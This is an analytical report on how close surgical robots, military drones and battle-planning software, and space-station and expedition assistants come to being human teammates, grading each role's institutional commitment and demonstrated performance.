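The best-known experiment in which a robot performed a surgical step alone is *SRT-H* (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer; Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A da Vinci research robot clipped and cut the duct that carries bile from the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it with blood. The robot succeeded on all eight of the pig gallbladders it had not seen in training, each of them outside the animal's body.

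The work consists of 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on the first tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after each action. It then repeats the sequence on the second tube. Even if each task had an independent 97% chance of success, a robot that could not recover from errors would complete all 17 only about 60% of the time.

To make recovery possible, the researchers divided the control software into two levels, each with its own policy, meaning a learned rule that turns what the cameras show into an action:

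1. Every three seconds the upper policy examines the five latest images from the endoscope. It produces an instruction for the next task, an instruction for correcting an error, and a flag that indicates whether a correction is necessary.
2. If the flag is on, the software passes the correction to the lower policy, for example an instruction to move the right gripper away. If it is off, the software passes on the task instruction.
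3. The lower policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

Both policies learned by imitating about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot's operators sometimes deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. Instructions between the two levels are in ordinary language, so a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking.

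*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the full paper, reports that in the tests the upper policy chose the right next task 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. The robot still completed the procedure on every gallbladder, which suggests that it could try again after a poor correction. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

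The paper's description of the robot as working "fully autonomously without human intervention" is true of its movements, but the robot paused while people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors, which a nurse usually does. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how people also prepared the training tissue. They dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible, clamped the duct so that bile would not leak, and used another robot arm and a rack to hold the tissue in position. They also excluded about 10% of the specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed. In a patient, exposing and identifying the tubes is a major part of the surgeon's work, and unusual anatomy makes it harder.

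The gallbladders did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot continued to perform well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but dye changes only how the tissue looks. A bleeding vessel can also force the surgeon to abandon the plan. New Atlas reports that the developers expect robots of this kind to operate on patients within the decade, but they have an interest in that forecast, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

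### The rabbit appendectomies

Yee and colleagues moved from dead tissue to live animals. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon performing 849 demonstrations, 135 minutes in all, on four rabbits. In most of the demonstrations, the surgeon rehearsed the cut without electric current. They then trained a policy on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms in four other rabbits, all on the same day. One arm grasped and lifted the appendix, and the other closed on it and cut it with an electrically heated instrument.

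The robot completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits. It was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control while one arm was in an awkward position, and a safety mechanism stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

People supervised the robot and did part of the task themselves. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked that they were in a suitable position, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. An operator had to permit the cutting current. Most importantly, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting.

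The researchers had designed software to recognize the phase from the video, but the endoscope used in the operations produced images unlike those the software was trained on. While the robot was in control, the software's phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, the robot lifted the appendix and closed its cutting instrument on the tissue in 81% of attempts when it received the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on a phase predictor trained on demonstration videos. Without the surgeon's keypresses, the three successes would have been much less likely.

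The robot needed information from the surgeon, but this arrangement is shared autonomy rather than teamwork. Human assistants normally follow the operation for themselves, and the surgeon speaks up only when the plan changes. Here the surgeon had to supply basic information that the robot should have worked out, and the robot gave no comparable help in return.

Yee and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train the policy on rabbit cadavers before training it on the live-animal recordings. They compared versions trained this way with versions trained only on the live recordings. Whether they used a quarter, half or all of the live recordings, both kinds passed the same acceptance tests, so the cadaver training did not change any decision about readiness for live animals. It clearly improved prediction only when they used a quarter of the live recordings.

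The researchers did not test a policy trained only on cadavers in a live rabbit, so their result does not fully support their conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Cadaver work also helped them choose among 31 designs and showed that good predictions do not guarantee safe movement. As they let more of the image-processing network adjust during training, its errors on recordings fell, but the share of simulated attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

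### Removing tumors from model kidneys

A surgeon watching a robot can see a badly placed clip, but a cut that leaves cancer cells behind may go unnoticed until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later. Kilmer and colleagues therefore had a person check each new cutting plan before their robot carried it out. The robot made 77 cuts to remove tumors from eight gel models of kidneys, and every cut left a margin of other tissue covering the tumor. The planned margin was 6 millimeters, and the average error was 1.6 millimeters.

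For such a step, the surgeon must be able to judge the plan in advance as well as stop the robot, so the robot has to present the plan in a form the surgeon can check quickly. The experiment imitated open surgery on an exposed kidney, with no surrounding organs in the way and no blood flow to interrupt. Real operations would leave the surgeon less time to think about each plan.

### The humanoid robots

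Liang and colleagues used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The operations attracted attention as the first of their kind. A senior surgeon controlled the robot's instruments from a console, much as surgeons do with a da Vinci system, so the operations do not demonstrate autonomy.

The surgeon spent 56 minutes actively controlling the robot in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, partly because breathing and slight movement of the robot's base shifted the points where the instruments entered the body. No suitable clip applier was available for the robot, so people moved one of its arms out of the area and placed the clips by hand. A human assistant did most of the bedside work. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue during the first operation.

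The study showed that a general-purpose robot's hardware could handle surgical tools in a live animal, though surgeons averaged 560 seconds on a standard training exercise with it, compared with 118 with a da Vinci. Surgeons teleoperated the robot, but Michael Yip, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego, "One of our goals is to develop the autonomous surgical assistant." The university suggests that the robot could fetch tools or clean the room after an operation. Fetching tools could become a teammate's role if the robot anticipated what the surgeon would need, but the pig operations did not test this.

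### How robots change talk and teamwork

Even a robot that makes no decisions changes how people work together. Hannah Pelikan, Amy Cheatle and colleagues studied this over two years at two hospitals for *Operating at a Distance* (2018). Team members stood close enough to touch in conventional operations, but the surgeon sat apart when using a teleoperated robot. People then had to make a new effort to keep track of the situation and of one another's mood. They also had to put into words what a colleague once picked up from a glance or a change of posture.

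Robots can also take over work that people learn from. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane compared robotic with traditional surgery at several hospitals and found that trainees did much less in robotic operations. Surgeons can use a trainee's help in open surgery, but they can do most of a robotic operation alone from the console. An autonomous camera or assistant could have a similar effect, since holding the camera is one way junior surgeons watch an operation closely and learn to anticipate the next step.

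Both studies concern teleoperated robots, so they can only suggest what would happen with autonomous ones. An autonomous camera might let the surgeon stay at the bedside and keep the team together. But it would still remove a person who hears the anesthetist's concerns and notices when the surgeon is struggling. Spoken commands would restore only part of that exchange because, as Colan and colleagues point out, voice systems can miss the nonverbal cues that surgeons give without thinking. Only four of the 32 studies they reviewed dealt with how surgeons and robots exchange information.

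### Grading the roles

The grades below use the commitment and demonstration scales introduced earlier. An animal trial falls between a simulation (2) and a trial in field conditions (3), because a live animal bleeds and breathes, but no patient's health is at stake and researchers choose the team.

| Role of the machine | Commitment | Demonstration | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that follows an instrument | 4 | 3 | Hospitals use Maestro, which offers the feature; Reuters reports an operation on a patient with another such camera |
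| Camera that chooses views by the step of the operation | 1 | 2–3 | Gao and colleagues' two kidney removals in live pigs |
| Assistant that handles tissue or thread by itself | 1 | 1–2 | Mostly models and simulations, with a few separate tasks in a live animal |
| Performer of a step | 3 | 2–3 | A US government health research agency helped fund Kilmer and colleagues; Yee and colleagues operated on live rabbits |

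The grade of 3 for commitment to performing a step reflects research funding, not a hospital's plan to use the robot. The humanoid has no demonstration grade as an autonomous assistant because a surgeon controlled it.

None of the four rows describes a full teammate. Statements such as Yip's support a commitment grade of at most 1 for that role, and demonstration has no grade yet. A useful first trial would test a camera that can report uncertainty. When the pig's bowel swelled, such a camera would have stayed in place, reported to the surgeon that it could not identify the tissue, and waited for an answer. Researchers could then measure whether the report came in time and whether the surgeon could answer it without losing track of the operation.

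## Military operations

Unlike a surgical team, which works on one patient in one room, a military team is often spread over a wide area, keeps in touch by radio and faces an opponent who studies it. Armed forces are trying machines in three roles in such teams. Drones fly with crewed fighters, software proposes plans to the people who direct a battle, and soldiers in Ukraine have fought with partly autonomous drones and targeting systems.

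Much of the public information about the fighter drones and the planning software comes from the US Air Force or from manufacturers. Their statements are good evidence that a test took place, but weaker evidence of how well the drones or software performed.

### Demands of the setting

An enemy changes tactics once a new machine starts to work, whereas a patient's anatomy does not adapt to surgical robots. Test results may therefore not hold a few months later, and a machine's demonstration grade can fall even though nobody has altered the machine.

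The enemy can also attack the links between team members. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so a drone no longer receives its operator's commands. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), onboard autonomy keeps Ukrainian systems working when people are jammed or delayed. Such autonomy also makes the machine less dependent on people. A teammate would need an agreement, made before the mission, about what it may do while out of contact, and a way to tell the others afterwards what it did.

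Rank determines who may give an order. A drone might receive one instruction from a fighter pilot and another from an operator on the ground, so someone has to decide beforehand whose order it should follow. Commanders are also responsible for what their units do, and rules on human judgment in the use of force limit what they may delegate to machines.

Military teams often include several people and several machines. A pilot who directs four drones has less attention for each one. The drones must avoid chasing the same target, and everyone must know who is directing which drone. A laboratory test with one person and one machine does not reproduce these conditions.

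### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. The service and the press often call them "loyal wingmen". General Atomics built one prototype, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built the other, the YFQ-44A or Fury. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026), the companies want the drones to share sensor data, maneuver with crewed aircraft and possibly fight.

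In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single Fury drone in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and issued "high-level tactical directives". The drone's software carried them out through what the service called dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, also relies on the Air Force's announcement, so neither article independently confirms the other.

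Earlier tests with the MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that is not one of the two prototypes, give a more detailed picture of how a pilot can direct such an aircraft:

1. The pilot selects a task on a tablet in the cockpit. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists flying to set points, patrolling an area and engaging an airborne threat.
2. A data link carries the command to the drone. In a 2025 test, a computing module on the F-22 connected the tablet to this link, according to a company release quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.
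3. Software on the drone turns the command into maneuvers, so the pilot does not steer with a joystick.
4. The pilot keeps command authority throughout and can give the drone another task. Military Times (2026) describes this division, in which pilots delegate tactical tasks but stay in command, as the aim of the whole concept.

The pilot decides what the drone should do, and the drone decides how to fly while doing it. The drone is therefore a supervised agent, which carries out the pilot's orders with more autonomy than a teleoperated aircraft. Besides following orders, a human wingman reports a second enemy aircraft, warns that fuel is low or objects that an order will not work, and the leader changes the plan in response. If a drone did these things during a flight and the pilot relied on them, that would be evidence that it was a teammate.

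General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the October flight "shows the power of crewed-uncrewed teaming". The flight showed that the connection works in the air, but not that teaming gives an advantage in combat. To show that, the Air Force would have to compare a fighter and its drone with two crewed fighters, with both pairs facing opponents who could choose their own tactics.

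#### Who was in control in the other tests

Several other flights sound similar but tested different things. An F-22 pilot first controlled a drone in this effort a year earlier, on October 21, 2025, over a Nevada range. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) relies on a press release from General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, called its own part in such a flight a breakthrough with "simple and intuitive interfaces", but a successful transmission does not show that a pilot under attack would find the interface simple.

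In February 2026, Military Times reported that the YFQ-42A had followed commands for more than four hours, but the commands came from a ground operator. That summer, crewed fighters flew alongside both prototypes. D'Urso notes that the fighters did not control the drones on those flights, so photographs of the aircraft in formation are not evidence of teamwork.

Other exercises focused on the work that supports flights. In April, the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) announced that an experimental unit of its combat command, rather than only test specialists, had operated the Fury to develop tactics and procedures. In July, both prototypes flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which *Air Force Fighter Drones Fly Their First Exercise Outside the Test Range* (De Vries, 2026) describes as their first use outside a formal test environment. These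 exercises help show whether a squadron could keep the drones flying, which any deployment requires, but they provide little evidence of how well a pilot and a drone coordinate.

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone developed in Australia, took part in Exercise Valiant Shield in June 2026. Boeing announced that it flew alongside eight types of crewed aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026 by Boeing* (2026). This does not establish whether any of their crews depended on the drone.

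In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, enabled several of the drones to fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft too far away to see. This is evidence that the drones can coordinate with one another, while the October flight had tested the connection between one pilot and one drone. The planned use needs both at once, because the pilot has to understand what a whole group of drones is doing and be able to redirect it.

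Exercise Emerald Flag was meant to bring the drones together with many crewed units. In mid-September, Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described it as a new kind of opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed forces. The announcement is evidence that the Air Force is committed to the drones, but their participation would add little evidence of how well they work with crews unless the Air Force also reported how many drones each pilot directed, how often people had to intervene, and what the drones did when a link failed.

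### Software that proposes battle plans

Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces from screens that show where everyone is. General Robert Claude, who sat with them during one experiment, was struck by how much information they had to handle. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether software can help. In each sprint, programmers had a week or two to build tools for one decision, and crews tried them in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

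US and Canadian battle managers took part in the first sprint, along with programmers from four companies and the Air Force. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools for each of the next two sprints, and British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for the third.

| Experiment | Decision | People without the software | Result with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline for comparison | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
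| DASH 2, 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which sequence of actions would carry out the commander's intent | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

The differences in speed are too large to dismiss, but how much they show about a team of people and software depends on what each experiment compared.

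The first sprint had the clearest design. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) explains that the crews first handled a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The software's errors were on par with human errors. However, because the crews always used the software second, they had more practice by then. Practice could explain part of a sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

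In the second sprint, people had trouble keeping up with the output. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible correction. At that rate, 90 of the 300 solutions to a problem would be unusable, and a person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check all 300.

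The errors were also hard to spot. Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). For example, the software might overlook which sensor suited the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* cites infrared-guided weapons proposed in unsuitable weather. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans and make the decisions for the foreseeable future. This is consistent with Henley's statement that the software was as accurate as people, since people also make many errors under pressure. In the third sprint, fewer than half of the human plans were viable.

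#### The 97% result

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third sprint, the best of several software tools scored 97%, while people overall scored 48%. The best human crew might have done much better than 48%, and the average tool might have done worse than 97%. These figures also compare plans generated by software with plans made by people. A test of teamwork would need a third figure for the plans that crews finally chose after working with the software.

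The conditions also favored the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants were used to air operations, but some problems involved cyberspace or a disabled ship. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but people forgot some of what they read, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the 97% result had also converted the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use.

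The result is still meaningful under these conditions, because real battles are also stressful and unfamiliar, and a tool that stores every missile's range could be valuable in one. But the 19-minute and one-minute times exclude the human work of preparing the data, and in a battle the documents might change faster than anyone could convert them. The simulation also could not fully reproduce weather, so organizers announced its effects manually, such as a closed airfield.

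Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute. His openness makes the Air Force's evidence more useful, but the service was still evaluating its own project. Henley's accounts of the three sprints omit the number of battle managers who took part. Henley writes that a human performance unit recorded workload and "teaming dynamics" during the second sprint but does not report the measurements, which would be better evidence about teamwork than the number of plans.

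#### A teammate or an adviser

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the battle laboratory, called the software "digital teammates". Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used it in the third sprint, said some of its proposals were "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Her trust grew as she worked with it. This is one participant's impression from a short experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the research on pilots who fly with automatic collision avoidance.

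As Nguyen describes it, the software is an adviser, the lightest form of supervised agent. It would begin to resemble a teammate if it asked about missing weather data before recommending a weapon, or warned the crew that an approved plan no longer worked because a refueling aircraft had turned back. The crew would then have to tell the software about their own changes of plan, because the quality of its next warning would depend on that information.

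The Air Force has since moved toward larger teams. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a 2026 experiment in which Space Force and Air Force personnel worked together, using a combination of tools from the first three sprints. Henley reports that a member of the Space Force led the mixed crew in a later sprint. Such experiments can show whether two tools give the same crew conflicting advice and who resolves the conflict. Finney told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that crews had been able to work together using their various machine aids. To test that claim, researchers would have to record who noticed each conflict and how long the crew took to settle it.

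### Ukraine's systems in wartime

Forces in the war in Ukraine face jamming and an opponent that adapts, both of which are mostly absent from the American tests. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Fire*, Tiwari and Babu (2026), two political scientists in India, compared three Ukrainian arrangements from 2022 to 2025. The first was GIS Arta, a platform that handles location intelligence. The second combined reconnaissance and attack drones, and the third was a decentralized network for finding targets, supported by volunteers. The study used technical reports, battlefield measurements and NATO doctrinal standards.

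Where the enemy did little jamming, the systems responded within 30 to 45 seconds and located targets to within two meters. They were highly vulnerable to electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and 31% of missions failed. The volunteer networks made decisions more slowly but were highly resilient.

The study was meant to test whether what it calls human-AI teams do better than people alone or fully autonomous systems, but three cases from a war are weak evidence. The arrangements had different purposes, users and equipment, and the enemy did not attack them all equally. The volunteer networks may have been resilient because they had no center to destroy, but simpler equipment or less Russian jamming could also explain their resilience.

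The 31% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Jamming disrupts teleoperated drones too, so if crews without the software failed on half of their missions under the same conditions, 31% would be an improvement. If they failed on a tenth, the software would have made them more vulnerable. Battlefield measurements are also less reliable because soldiers under fire have little time to record failures and armies have reasons to publicize successes.

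Measures of speed and precision do not show whether a system identified the target correctly. A system can locate a vehicle to within two meters and still mistake whose it is. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes human approval as a safety measure because software has sometimes misidentified objects. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much such systems improve on people working without them, though it is good evidence that electronic warfare is a central problem for these systems.

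#### Who decides to attack

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines three arrangements that military writers distinguish. With a human "in the loop", the machine may use force only after a person authorizes it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts without authorization, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without authorization or supervision. The first two correspond to supervision by consent and by veto.

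Sources disagree about how much human control Ukraine keeps over attacks. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that fully autonomous warfare remains an aspiration, that partial autonomy has advanced most in the air, and that human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a Lieber Institute post, argues that the war has left the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead".

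Both could be largely right. A rule about every attack fails if some drones attack without approval, even if people approve most of the others. The dispute also depends on what counts as approval. Suppose an operator selects a vehicle, the enemy jams the link, and the drone completes the attack alone. One observer could say that a person approved the attack, and another that the machine carried it out when nobody could stop it. They would have to agree on this before counting cases. The Cipher Brief criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on how much human control there should be, with little evidence about what happens in practice.

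The Lieber Institute's post proposes that commanders take responsibility earlier, by choosing the program and marking on a map where it may operate. This could make a person accountable for a drone that loses contact, but the person and the drone would interact little once the mission began, so the drone would hardly be a teammate.

In Tiwari and Babu's study, a platform that gathers and passes on locations is better described as a tool than as a teammate, and a drone that performs part of an attack under a person's supervision is better described as a supervised agent. The people in the volunteer networks come closest to working intensively as a team, but they do much of that work with one another rather than with the systems.

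### Grading the roles

These grades apply to what the machines do now, on the same scales as for surgery.

| Role | Kind of machine | Commitment | Demonstration | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a fighter pilot's directives | Supervised agent | 3 | 2–3 | The Air Force and manufacturers |
| Software that proposes battle plans | Adviser | 3 | 2 | The Air Force, including officers' interviews |
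| Ukrainian targeting systems and partly autonomous drones | Tools and supervised agents | 4 | 4 | Ukrainian officials, one comparative study and outside analysts |

The fighter drones score close to 4 for commitment. The Air Force requested nearly $1 billion for them, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*, but de Vries notes that Anduril's Ohio production line had no production contract when its first Fury was completed in July. The drones score between 2 and 3 for demonstration because the aircraft were real but the combat was simulated. The planning software scores 3 for commitment because the sprints belong to an established Air Force program, although they produced no tool that was ready to use.

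The Ukrainian systems get a 4 for demonstration because Small Wars Journal describes drones and ground robots as already routine in logistics and combat. The grade reflects this use and does not measure whether the machines succeed. It also applies only to the jamming, targets and tactics of this war, so another army that bought the same drone would have to test it against its own likely opponent.

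None of the machines has qualified for a demonstration grade as a teammate. Finney's reference to "digital teammates" and Wilsbach's remark about teaming support a grade of 1 for commitment to that role, because neither officer specified what the machine would have to notice, report or ask for.

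## Expeditions in space, at the poles and under water

An expedition often can't replace a specialist it loses, while an army usually can. A crew on its way to Mars or a party wintering in Antarctica has to manage with the people, skills and spare parts it brought. If four people cover medicine, engineering, piloting and science, only one person may have each skill.

In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at the Soviet Antarctic station Novolazarevskaya, developed appendicitis. He removed his own appendix while colleagues with no surgical training passed him instruments and held a mirror. A machine with medical knowledge, or one that could reliably hand over the right instrument, would have helped him. But if a machine breaks down on an expedition, the same few people also have to repair it.

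### Decisions during the signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometers per second, so the one-way delay depends only on distance:

delay = distance ÷ speed of light

Mars is between about 54.6 million and 401 million kilometers from Earth. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so they take about 3 to 22 minutes to cover that distance, and better radios cannot shorten this. ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026) gives a maximum delay of 44 minutes because a question and its answer each have to make the trip.

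The crew's actual wait is longer because people need time at both ends:

wait = time to describe the problem + 2 × delay + time to work out an answer

Suppose an astronaut on Mars develops severe pain in one side. The crew takes 2 minutes to describe it, and doctors on Earth take 10 minutes to agree on advice. The advice arrives after about 18 minutes when Mars is closest and 57 minutes when it is farthest. If the doctors instead ask a question, such as whether the patient has a fever, the crew at the longer distance waits at least another 45 minutes for a reply after answering.

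During that hour the crew has to decide whether to give a painkiller, whether the cause could be more urgent than a kidney stone, and whether to scan the patient. In a crew of four, one person is ill and another is treating them, so only two are left to run everything else.

An equipment failure can leave even less time. If smoke comes from behind a panel, the crew has minutes to put on masks, account for everyone, find the source and decide whether to cut the power. At the longer distance, their report takes 22 minutes to reach Earth. Mission control can help plan the repair, but its advice on fighting the fire would arrive too late.

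The delay also affects who leads. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a classification in which some teams are led from outside by an "external manager". Flight controllers partly fill this role for the International Space Station. They could still plan a Mars crew's week, but they could not direct its response to an emergency. A machine on board might take over some of their support, such as watching sensor readings and finding the right procedure, if it could work without a link to Earth.

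### Flying robots on the space station

NASA's *Astrobee* describes three robots on the space station as "robotic teammates". The Astrobees are toaster-sized cubes that move through the air using fans and nozzles. In *Astrobee*, their engineers Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues (2026) give them the more limited job of mainly letting visiting researchers run experiments without using much of the astronauts' time. A typical session with the previous robots, SPHERES, could take an astronaut four hours. Astrobees return to their dock and recharge by themselves, so they need astronauts mostly for changing equipment, maintenance and the occasional rescue.

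In six years, the Astrobee team completed more than 165 operations on the International Space Station. These took over 1,200 hours at the control consoles, and the crew took part in only about 220 of those hours. This saved the astronauts time, but ground operators watched every flight and took control for simple tasks and when something went wrong. On Mars, the crew would have to supervise the robots themselves, or the robots would have to work without supervision.

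In 2019, engineers tested how the Astrobee robots react to people. A hovering Astrobee resisted an astronaut's push, kept its position when the astronaut partly covered its navigation camera, and stopped when the astronaut moved into its path. The results suggest that people and robots can safely share a corridor, but the tests involved little coordination between them.

Routine operations proved harder than the designers expected. The robots navigate by comparing camera images with a map, and the station's interior changes so often that the maps needed frequent updates. Operators needed more than the planned hour of training to deal with a robot that had lost its position. Alexandrov and colleagues report that frequent anomalies led most researchers to let the specialist team command the robots.

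The robots also have lights and a laser pointer that could show people what the robots are about to do, but only two student programming competitions used any of these that way. The engineers now suggest that perhaps they should have left out extras such as the flashlights, laser pointer and microphone. Although a robot used as a flying laboratory can do without them, an astronaut working beside a robot needs some way to know its next move.

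A more recent experiment sped up an Astrobee's route planning. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) reports the first use of machine learning to help control a robot on the station. A model trained on thousands of earlier solutions drafted a path, and a conventional program refined it while enforcing the safety limits. The researchers ran 18 paths around virtual obstacles with and without the draft, and planning was 50 to 60% faster with it. Astronauts only set up the equipment and put it away. A researcher sent instructions to ground operators, who relayed them to the robot. The experiment is good evidence of faster planning, but the robot and the crew did not depend on each other during it.

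#### Robots that talk to the crew and to each other

CIMON, a floating sphere developed by the German space agency DLR and the manufacturer Airbus, converses with astronauts. On 29 July 2025, it took part in ICHIBAN, a demonstration with the Japanese camera robot Int-Ball2 (NASA, 2025). Astronaut Takuya Onishi spoke commands to CIMON, which passed them to Int-Ball2 in another module and displayed the pictures it sent back, according to IBM's *Les agences spatiales allemande et japonaise franchissent une etape importante*. NASA's *Muscles, AI Robotics Research Assisting Astronauts as Next Crew Nears Launch* reports that engineers on the ground tested CIMON's ability to command the camera.

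A DLR official quoted by IBM predicted that the achievement "will significantly improve support for astronauts". The demonstration showed that two robots built by different agencies could work together. To show that support had improved, the agencies would also have to measure, for example, whether the robots helped an astronaut find a missing tool sooner. Public engagement was among the demonstration's stated aims, so it could succeed without saving the crew time.

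According to Alexandrov and colleagues, CIMON relies on AI on the ground to hold a conversation. With that arrangement, an astronaut on Mars would wait about 45 minutes for each reply when the planet is farthest from Earth.

#### From experiments to chores

Astrobees could do some of the crew's routine work, such as filming the station's interior or measuring noise. Researchers have equipped them with a reader that locates tagged items and with microphones that can detect failing machinery. But Alexandrov and colleagues say that someone still has to make a business case for replacing the astronauts' own surveys, and that discussions about this are only beginning.

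NASA's commitment is also weaker than the word "teammates" implies. In May 2025 the agency decided to hand the robots to a private operator, according to JAXA's *Ground Test and Technical Rehearsal of Astrobee* (2026). That September it chose Arkisys, under an agreement that provides no funding. NASA (2025) wrote in its announcement that such robots "could one day take over routine maintenance tasks". Arkisys (2026) announced in January that the system was operational again, so researchers can keep using it, but this does not commit NASA to making the robots part of a crew.

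A cargo-handling robot called Joy may start work on the ISS in 2027. All About Industries' *Space Robot to Work on the ISS Starting in 2027* says that Joy will identify and deliver freight independently "in the long term", which suggests that it won't be fully autonomous when it arrives.

### Medical and fault-finding assistants

NASA and Google have developed the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, software to advise the astronaut responsible for a crew's medical care. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept. Its developers scored it on simulated cases with a framework used for examining medical students. It correctly diagnosed 88% of ankle injuries, 80% of ear pain cases and 74% of flank pain cases, according to CIOTechOutlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions*.

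The lowest score, 74%, matters for the emergency described above because kidney stones typically cause flank pain. At that accuracy, the software would be wrong in about one case in four. The medical officer might catch some of those mistakes, or might accept a wrong diagnosis they would not have made alone. The software's score does not measure this, so researchers would have to compare how the same medical officers perform with and without the software.

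In June 2026, *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reported that NASA was testing a version of the assistant that needs no connection to Earth. Red Hat, which supplies software for the project, says that this version analyzes text and images on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the station. The developers plan to demonstrate it to NASA's leaders, who will then evaluate its further use. Working offline removes a serious obstacle to using the assistant on Mars, but NASA has not yet decided whether to give it to a crew.

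NASA and Google are now adding a robot. If an astronaut had severe back pain that might come from a kidney stone, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment. ICT&health reports that the human medical officer would still interpret the images and decide on treatment. The robot and the officer would work in sequence, but in this example the robot could save the officer from leaving the patient or calling away one of the two people running the spacecraft.

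*NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) calls the robot a proof of concept, and *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its success rate as 85%. If that rate held in an emergency, the crew would have to step in on about one task in seven. They could plan for this if the robot reported at once that it could not find the ultrasound probe, but if it kept searching without telling them, they could lose more time than it saved.

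Both systems are meant to support a human medical officer. Rogozov's case suggests a harder test, in which the medical officer is the patient. Someone with little training would have to scan the officer and judge the software's advice, so the software would have to give instructions for holding the probe as well as help interpret the image.

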